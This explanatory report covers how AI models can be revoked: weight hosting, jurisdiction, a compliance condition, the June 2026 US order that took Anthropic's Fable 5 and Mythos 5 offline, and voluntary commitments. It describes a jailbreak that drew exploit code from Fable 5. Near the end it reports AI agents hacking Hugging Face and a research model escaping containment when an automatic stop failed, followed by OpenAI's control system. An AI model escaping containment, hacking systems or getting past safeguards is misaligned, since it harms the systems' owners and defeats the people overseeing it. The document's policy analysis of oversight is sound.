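# Enforcing the Revocation of AI Models When Developers Must Choose to Comply

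## What it means to revoke an AI model, and who has to comply

Revoking an AI model means ending its use, or access to it, after its developer has released it. A government may revoke a model that it judges dangerous or unlawful. A developer may do so because the model misbehaves or because a customer breaks the terms of use. The effect of a revocation depends on recognition, which is the decision of a developer, host, platform or user to treat the revocation as binding and act on it. Recognition is likely when the revoking party can punish a refusal, and much less likely when the company running the model is in another country. In June 2026, a US order took offline two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whereas in 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had rejected the authority of Italy's data protection regulator.

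### Where the weights are

A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. These are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The chat window, content filters and customer accounts are software separate from those files.

The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. Users send questions to those servers and receive answers, but never hold the weights. The developer can therefore close an account, block a country or switch back to an earlier version, and the change takes effect immediately for everyone concerned. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a finer scale, from models that no outsider can use, through those offered in apps and programming interfaces,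 to those whose weights, code and training data are free for any use. The most important step on that scale for revocation is the one where the weights leave the developer's control.

Bengio and colleagues explain that once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can withdraw every copy, because people may have stored them on their own machines or posted them elsewhere. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters many casual users, but a motivated user can still find a copy.

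In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models, one hosted and one open-weight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They accept that ending service can make a model much harder to get, but say there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies that already exist.

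Theft could put a hosted model in the same position. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### The parties and what they can end

Several parties keep a model in use. The developer trains it and usually sells access to it. A cloud company owns the servers and may also offer the model to its own customers. A repository, such as Hugging Face, stores weights for download, and an app store supplies apps that give phone users access to a hosted model. Chip makers sell the processors and can refuse to sell more, but they ordinarily cannot control a chip once a customer has it. The user may be a person with a phone or a company with its own data centre. The parties between the developer and the user, including network operators, are intermediaries.

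Each party involved in making a model available decides separately whether to recognise a revocation. For a purely hosted model, the developer's decision can be enough, and if the developer refuses, an app store or network operator can still cut off many users in its own country. Open-weight models involve more parties. As Casper and colleagues point out, they are often modified and redistributed many times, in more than one jurisdiction, and a single order may apply to only one of those parties.

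"Revocation" covers acts that differ a good deal in what they stop.

| Act | What it ends | Who has to act | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off access | The connection of a user, or a whole country, to a hosted model | Developer, cloud company, app store or network operator | The model, and everyone else's access |
| Withdrawal | Further supply of the model | Developer, repository or app store | Copies already supplied |
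| Recall | Copies already supplied | Every holder of a copy, unless someone can disable copies remotely | Copies whose holders refuse or stay hidden |
| Ending a model licence | The user's private permission to use the model | The user | A file that still runs |
| Banning use | The lawfulness of using the model in one territory | Users there | Use elsewhere, and use that nobody detects |

News reports of a model being "taken down" usually don't distinguish withdrawal, which stops supply, from recall, which stops use. The distinction matters little for a hosted model, because users hold no copies and stopping supply also stops use. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it in an afternoon by deleting a page, but a recall needs the cooperation of thousands of strangers who hold copies.

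The word "licence" also has two meanings here. A model licence is a set of private terms, based on copyright or contract, under which a developer lets others use its model. If the developer ends it, a user who continues may be breaching the contract or infringing copyright, and the developer can sue. A state licence is official permission for an activity that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority that grants it can suspend it. Withdrawing either licence does not change the model's weights. A ban on use does not require the developer's cooperation, but the state then has to find the users.

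### Making rules for people abroad, and enforcing them

A state's power to make rules reaches much further than its power to enforce them. Lawyers call the first prescriptive jurisdiction. The second, enforcement jurisdiction, is the power to compel compliance by the state's own acts, such as seizing property or arresting someone. (Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, also separates out the power of courts to decide cases.)

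States make rules that reach far beyond their borders. Under the "effects doctrine", a state applies its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home, which can easily include online services because people everywhere can open the same website. Oxman recounts that in 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to act against the sale of Nazi goods on its auction site, although Yahoo was an American company with servers in the United States and aimed the service mainly at Americans. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to companies outside the Union that target people inside it. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, written for the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, considers even this reach open to challenge, because the effects doctrine requires a *substantial* effect and the GDPR requires only targeting.

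The leading authority on enforcement is still the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which France and Turkey disputed Turkey's right to try a French officer over a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that no state can "exercise its power in any form" inside another state's borders unless some rule permits it, in the text reproduced by Open Casebook. Turkey won because it was trying the officer on its own territory. According to *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* (Ryngaert, 2015), a state enforces its law within its own territory, by arresting a person who comes there voluntarily or by seizing a defendant's local property. For anything else, it generally needs the other state's help.

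The same limit applies to investigations. A regulator's inspection is an act of its state, so Kastlová concludes that a European data protection authority always needs a foreign state's consent to investigate there. The US Federal Trade Commission has signed memoranda on mutual assistance with the Dutch and Irish authorities, but these are not legally binding and cover only conduct that both sides prohibit.

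Recall is especially difficult to enforce abroad because a regulator that orders a foreign company to delete a model's weights has no right to enter the data centre and check. It is also unclear whether the regulator could legally inspect or disable the model over a network. Ryngaert described the law as not fully settled on whether the prohibition on enforcement abroad covers remote searches of computers, and disabling a model on someone else's server goes well beyond a search.

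### Why courts do not collect another country's fines

A regulator that cannot collect a fine abroad might ask the courts there to do so, but they generally refuse. In *Wisconsin v Pelican Insurance Co* (1888), the US Supreme Court stated broadly that courts do not execute another country's penal laws. The rule covers criminal sentences and also suits by a state to recover money penalties under its ordinary regulations. Calling a fine "civil" or "administrative" therefore does not avoid it.

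The rule still applies today, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* explains. Thirty-eight US states and the District of Columbia have adopted one of two uniform acts that presume in favour of recognising foreign money judgments, but both acts exclude fines and penalties. The main international treaty, HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), does not help either. It covers civil and commercial matters but not administrative ones, and it separately excludes privacy and intellectual property. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

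Kastlová takes as a test case the €525,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Locatefamily.com for failing to appoint a representative in the EU. Treating the company as US-based, Kastlová concludes that US courts would very likely decline to enforce such a fine, and that most other jurisdictions seem to follow a similar rule. This conclusion applies to companies with no establishment, representative or assets in the EU. If a company has assets there, the regulator can pursue them under local law.

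Courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines because a fine serves the policy of the state that imposes it, and a court that collects it uses its own state's power to advance that policy. A court that collected some foreign fines and refused others would also have to pass judgment on foreign governments, which judges regard as an affront to the equality of states. Clopton (2016), in *Judging Foreign States*, objects that US courts routinely judge foreign laws, judgments and entire legal systems in cases that attract less attention. That is a good objection to the reasoning, but courts still follow the rule. Legislatures and treaty-makers have created exceptions. Some mutual legal assistance treaties provide for the enforcement of fines, Transnational Litigation Blog notes, and since 2000 the US Attorney General has been able to ask a federal court to enforce certain foreign forfeiture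 judgments. For data privacy, Kastlová found no relevant agreement in force.

An order to take a model offline might be slightly easier to enforce abroad than a fine. According to Kastlová, the order would have to be final, follow a fair procedure, avoid any element of punishment and respect constitutional values such as freedom of expression, and even then its prospects would be "uncertain at best". A foreign order to remove weights from an American repository could well fail the last condition. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, records some commenters' argument that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Private claims are easier to enforce abroad. A developer that wins compensation for breach of a model licence holds an ordinary civil judgment, which is not subject to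 the rule against foreign penalties.

### When a developer complies

A simple condition brings these considerations together. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator actually collects a sanction and *S* the size of that sanction. Let *V* be the value of what the regulator can itself withhold, such as its market, assets on its territory or supplies that the developer needs, and *C* the cost of complying. Defiance costs the developer *pS* + *V* on average, and compliance costs it *C*. A developer that looks only at cost therefore complies when

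*pS* + *V* > *C*

In a hypothetical case, a foreign regulator threatens a €15m fine that it has a 5% chance of collecting. It can also withhold €2m of business, and complying would cost the developer €10m. The developer's expected loss from defying the regulator is 0.05 × 15 + 2 = €2.75m, which is less than the cost of complying, so it defies the regulator. Raising the fine is a poor remedy, because at a 5% chance of collection it would have to exceed €160m to change the result. But if the regulator can withhold €40m of business, the expected loss rises to €40.75m and the developer complies, even though the chance of collecting the fine is still 5%.

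Foreign courts refuse to collect fines, which keeps *p* low, so a regulator has to compensate through *V*. This favours large markets, and countries that control something the developer cannot buy elsewhere.

*V* is easy to overstate, though. Suppose the regulator orders the developer to stop offering the model in the regulator's country. The developer loses that model's local sales whether it obeys or defies the order and has its service blocked, so those sales appear on both sides of the condition and cancel out. The regulator's remaining leverage is whatever the developer would keep by obeying: its other products, its next model, and its local offices.

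The developer's home state can also affect its choice. Oxman describes "blocking statutes", by which some states forbid their nationals to cooperate in enforcing foreign laws, and "claw back" statutes, which let a company recover at home what it paid under a foreign judgment that exceeded the proper limits of jurisdiction. A blocking statute adds a domestic penalty to *C*, while a claw-back statute reduces the effective *S*. Some companies also obey because they expect to need the regulator's goodwill later, or because they do not want customers to see them defying the law. *V* can include these motives, but it then becomes very hard to estimate.

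The same condition applies to intermediaries, but it often gives them good reason to obey an order that the developer ignores. A cloud company with data centres and customers in the regulator's country has assets there to seize, so *p* is close to 1 and *V* is large. Dropping one of the many models it offers may also cost it little.

### How much use an order ends

Even full obedience by one party may achieve little, so a second measure is the share of the model's use that ends, which is the total share running through the parties that obey. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of an open-weight model's use runs through the developer's own service, 25% through cloud companies and 15% on private copies. An order ends 60% of use if only the developer obeys, and 85% if the cloud companies obey too. The last 15% continues until the people holding the copies choose to stop. A purely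 hosted model has no private copies, so its developer and cloud partners can together end all of its use.

These are best cases, because users move to other channels. If a third of those who lose the developer's service download a copy instead, the order that only the developer obeys ends 40% of use. Real shares are hard to determine for open-weight models because nobody monitors their use centrally. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking these models among the main obstacles to managing their risks. A country may shut down every channel on its own territory, but NTIA warns that the risks will persist regardless of US policy if other countries able to develop such models leave weights freely available.

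Some uses of a model are also more dangerous than others. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing a model from a repository mostly stops casual users. The people most determined to misuse it are the most likely to have kept a copy, so an order that ends 85% of use could still leave most of the danger in place.

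## The 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

When the US government issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic, it was in about the best position a government can have to revoke a model, because the models were hosted and their developer was based in the United States. A letter from the Commerce Department ended all use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within hours. Lawyers still dispute the letter's legal basis, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

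### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, particularly against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

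Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the government heard about it. One official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration sent the letter after trying and failing to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available.

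Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter dropping the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow.

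Some websites give a different account of how the outage ended. For example, corsummit (2026) reported that Fable 5 came back on 18 June with identity checks and limits by nationality. Anthropic's dates contradict this, and one of its customers sued the government on 23 June because the customer still had no access.

### What Anthropic promised in return

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* lists the terms that Lutnick named. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own announcement is more detailed and contains four commitments:

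- Before a broad release, government partners can test any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help them.
- When Anthropic learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, tell the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for government testing.
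- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared but voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests to the main model. In more than 99% of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often.

It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the order. Anthropic describes the four commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had already been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The classifier is the clearest concession, because Anthropic built it to block behaviour it considered harmless.

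### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, made it in public. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and export controls as a reluctant last resort. The official who spoke to Axios said the lockdown needed to last until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps a few weeks.

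Anthropic describes a much more limited technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

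These tests are specific enough for others to repeat, but Anthropic ran them in its own defence, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers reported. They do not show what a more persistent attacker might have obtained from Fable 5 by the same method.

The government's account is graver and much less specific. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions about the decision before a House committee. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Yet researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed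 that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with shutting down the model over the old safeguards.

If Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do everything described in Amazon's report, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to Kimi, which Commerce has no power to turn off.

### How an "is informed" letter works

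Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on what people may send out of the United States. BIS administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Ordinarily, exporters check their goods against a list of controlled items that BIS publishes. With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead notifies one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export.

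The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that precede most federal rules. Rozenshtein recounts that BIS had previously used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off, and this one went through no interagency review.

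Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 Act that allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

The other is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). It lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert it to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce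 did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

Commerce also needed the "deemed export" rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign. If someone in a San Francisco office shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, they have legally exported it to Canada.

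Under Commerce's reasoning, the two models are controlled items, and giving a foreign person access to either one is an export, or a deemed export if the person is in the United States. Every such export needs a licence. Because Anthropic had none, Commerce's reasoning implies that each answer either model gave to a foreign user would break the law. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

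### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The second step is the weak one, because users of a hosted model never receive its weights. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be treating as the export, each of which would cover a very different group of people.

| What counts as exported | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
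| Particular answers from the model | Foreign users whose answers help them develop or use a controlled item | The letter named the models and no controlled item |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as no export |

Only the third reading supports an order this broad, and it goes against BIS's past positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on BIS's website.

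Harvard Law Review finds the same approach in a 2016 rule, in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule. An employer can therefore give a foreign employee in the United States a complete working program without making a deemed export. It would be odd to treat it as a deemed export when the same employee types questions into a program on a remote server.

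Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology slowly through distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. A rival that asks a model enough questions can copy some of its abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also work back from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the regulations still exclude object code. That reply seems fair for an ordinary customer but is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen queries. Even so, an order aimed at distillation would not need to cut off a Canadian lawyer's drafting software.

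Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". People have cited this as support for the order, but the support is narrower than it appears. Writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein thought that export control clearly fit the models' weights and arguably fit their answers. But the global shutdown depended on treating access as an export, and Rozenshtein considered it far from clear that remote use is an export at all. Later legal commentary is more sceptical in tone but does not really contradict this.

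In June 2026, US export regulations still included a control on model weights, but it was not being enforced, and Lutnick's letter did not rely on it. Even if enforced, a control on weights would not have restricted Anthropic's customers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created the control in January 2025 as export classification 4E091, which BIS limited to certain advanced closed-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026.

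### What became of the lawsuit and the bill

The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set aside the order and bar its enforcement.

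Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's further claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model.

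Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. No ruling in the case has been reported, and a ruling on the merits now looks unlikely because US courts usually dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in force. They can make an exception if the government may well do the same thing again, and Legion would have a reasonable argument for one.

Congress had been considering the same gap in the law before the order. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill, would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could control foreigners' remote access to items already subject to export rules. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records. Critics of the June order cite that vote as evidence against Commerce, because the House would have had little reason to grant BIS a power it already had. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee,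 where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in August. There has been no report of movement since.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns chips. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that this narrows BIS's older position on remote use without overturning it. The rule does not make a conversation with a hosted model an export. Another letter like the one Commerce sent in June would rest on the same contested reading, and Congress has still not given Commerce an express recall power like the one in the EU's AI law.

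### Why Anthropic obeyed at once

The order's doubtful legal basis did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic complied the same evening, though it said publicly that the order was a mistake and fell short of the transparent statutory process it wanted.

Under the condition set out earlier, a developer complies when *pS* + *V* exceeds *C*, and in this case *p*, *S* and *V* were all large. The chance *p* that a US agency could collect a penalty from a San Francisco company was close to 1, and the sanction *S* included prosecution. *V*, the value of what the government could otherwise withhold, was also high. Bove notes that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, which a continuing dispute with the government could have endangered. The cost of complying, *C*, was the income from two models for as long as the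 order lasted. Anthropic had launched both only three days before and could keep selling its other models.

Anthropic had just declined a request from the same officials to hold back the same model. The letter clearly added a legal duty with penalties attached. Better evidence does not seem to explain why Anthropic then complied, because the company says that at the time of the letter the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

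Anthropic could have sued, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. But if it had kept serving foreign users during the lawsuit and then lost, it risked prosecution for each day of service, so it was safer to switch the models off first and argue afterwards. The order lasted 18 days, and lawsuits usually take much longer. A government with this much power over a developer can have a model taken offline, obtain concessions and allow the model back before a judge decides whether the order was lawful.

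Kessler told the committee that companies that stay outside the voluntary review scheme in an executive order of 2 June now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, by then, OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Anthropic also went further than the order required. Commerce had prohibited access only by foreigners, and Americans lost the models because the company could not tell the two groups apart. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It put political pressure on the government, since American businesses were among those complaining. If developers learn to verify nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreigners. Washington would then face less opposition at home and might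 use the power more readily.

### Customers and resellers who lost the models too

Many people used Fable 5 without dealing with Anthropic directly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude models through their clouds, and smaller companies build products that pass customers' requests to a Claude model. All of them lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same time. The three cloud companies are American, so if one had wanted to keep the models running, Commerce could have sent it a separate letter.

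Companies abroad had even less say. A software firm in Lyon that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost access on the evening of 12 June. The French authorities could not have helped, because the firm had no copy of the model that it could run without Anthropic. Better identity checks would not have preserved its access either, since companies incorporated outside the United States count as foreign persons under the export rules. Legion is a US company, but its Canadian developers would have stayed locked out even if Anthropic had been able to restore access for Americans.

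Allied governments also lost access. Some were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The same article quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, on the danger of becoming "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Commerce began relaxing the order for American organisations first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners.

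This reaction could weaken the US export-control power that led to it. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own. His examples include night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. If a foreign bank moves half its work to a European or Chinese model after June 2026, another Commerce letter can't cut off that half.

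### A foreign developer, or weights already downloaded

If BIS sent the same letter to a developer in Hangzhou, the rule on military-intelligence uses might well not cover the developer's model. The rule applies only to items subject to the EAR, and a Chinese company would have trained the model and be running it in China. Even if BIS found an argument that the rule applied, the threat of penalties would mean little to a company with no staff or property in the United States.

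A letter to an American cloud company that also hosts the Chinese model would be more likely to work, though the developer's own service would continue. Commerce can also withhold chips, as it does under the November rule. That may hold back the developer's next model or limit how many customers it can serve, but the chips it already has will keep running the current model.

Downloaded weights are harder still to control, even when the developer is American. Export rules govern transfers, but a person in Ohio who runs a downloaded model on a home computer exports nothing, and a person in Brazil who already has a copy needs no further transfer. The EAR also exempt published material. Harvard Law Review cites an exception, in 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, for software that is already widely disseminated. That exception fits a freely downloadable model much better than it fits Fable 5, whose code and weights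 Anthropic never distributed. The 2025 control on weights also exempted open-weight models because, Reddie explains, nobody can practically contain their distribution after publication.

The effect of an "is informed" letter on an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on whether Commerce sends it before release. Until then, the weights are unpublished files on an American company's servers. Commerce could forbid the company to send them abroad, which in practice means forbidding it to post them on the open internet. It would have a stronger legal basis than it had against Fable 5 because the weights themselves would be leaving the country, though the company could still raise the First Amendment. After release, a letter to the developer would not affect copies already downloaded.

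## Voluntary promises to stop, and how they become enforceable

About two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, the White House persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model, without issuing an order. Such a request works only if the developer chooses to comply, because refusing breaks no law. Large developers have also publicly promised to stop under certain conditions, and California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety rules.

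### The June 2026 executive order and the GPT-5.6 request

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before release. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days.

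Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that approves medicines. The final order excludes that. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Steptoe points out that developers who take part still gain some advantages.

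Agencies had until 1 August to design the review, but in late June the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request went beyond the review in the executive order, which gives officials early access to a model but does not let them choose its customers.

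OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a limited preview to around 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the broad release followed on 9 July.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's position. There is no report that either White House office threatened a penalty, and the executive order contains none. But Anthropic had recently turned down a request from the administration and then received a binding letter, and Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI had to answer. Commerce could have sent OpenAI a similar letter, relying on the same disputed reading of the law. OpenAI's explanation suggests that it cooperated for practical reasons. In a blog post quoted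 in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", but that it was cooperating because this was the strongest path to broader availability within weeks.

Agreeing to the request also cost OpenAI only about two weeks of wider sales. Because OpenAI was delaying a release, no customer lost a model that its business already depended on. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would cost a developer much more, so the GPT-5.6 case is weak evidence that a developer would accept a revocation on request.

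### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government said that, "in the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek was not among the original 16, though other companies joined later.

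The company that makes this promise to stop also decides when it applies. If a developer concludes that its safeguards are good enough, neither government has any authority under the commitments to overrule it. It is also unclear how far the promise covers a model already in use. A developer that hosts its model in a sense deploys it again each day it keeps the servers running, so it could honour the promise by switching them off. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, a promise not to deploy it has little effect.

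Signatories can also rewrite the limits they set for themselves. OpenAI's limits are in its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It also said it would revise the framework to cover more of the training process and better reflect future models, with the aim of strengthening the safeguards. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI was dropping its promise, but it was free to rewrite the framework when a model might already have reached one of the limits.

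By mid-September OpenAI had released Astra models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Under the Seoul commitments alone, the accusation could only have damaged OpenAI's reputation, but by 2026 a California statute also applied.

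### What OpenAI did when it paused

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best recent evidence of what a developer will stop voluntarily. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the model repository Hugging Face. The company immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August.

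OpenAI acknowledged that pausing work on future models came at great cost and delayed its research, but its existing products stayed on sale. A developer willing to delay its next model may be much less willing to withdraw one that already earns money.

On 20 September another research model escaped its restricted environment, and the automatic stop that should have ended the run failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training a second time because its earlier security improvements had not been enough (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards stage by stage, beginning with isolating models during research.

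The company described a central system for stopping research jobs the same month. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system identifies a job that should stop and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
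2. Control Room marks the job as terminated.
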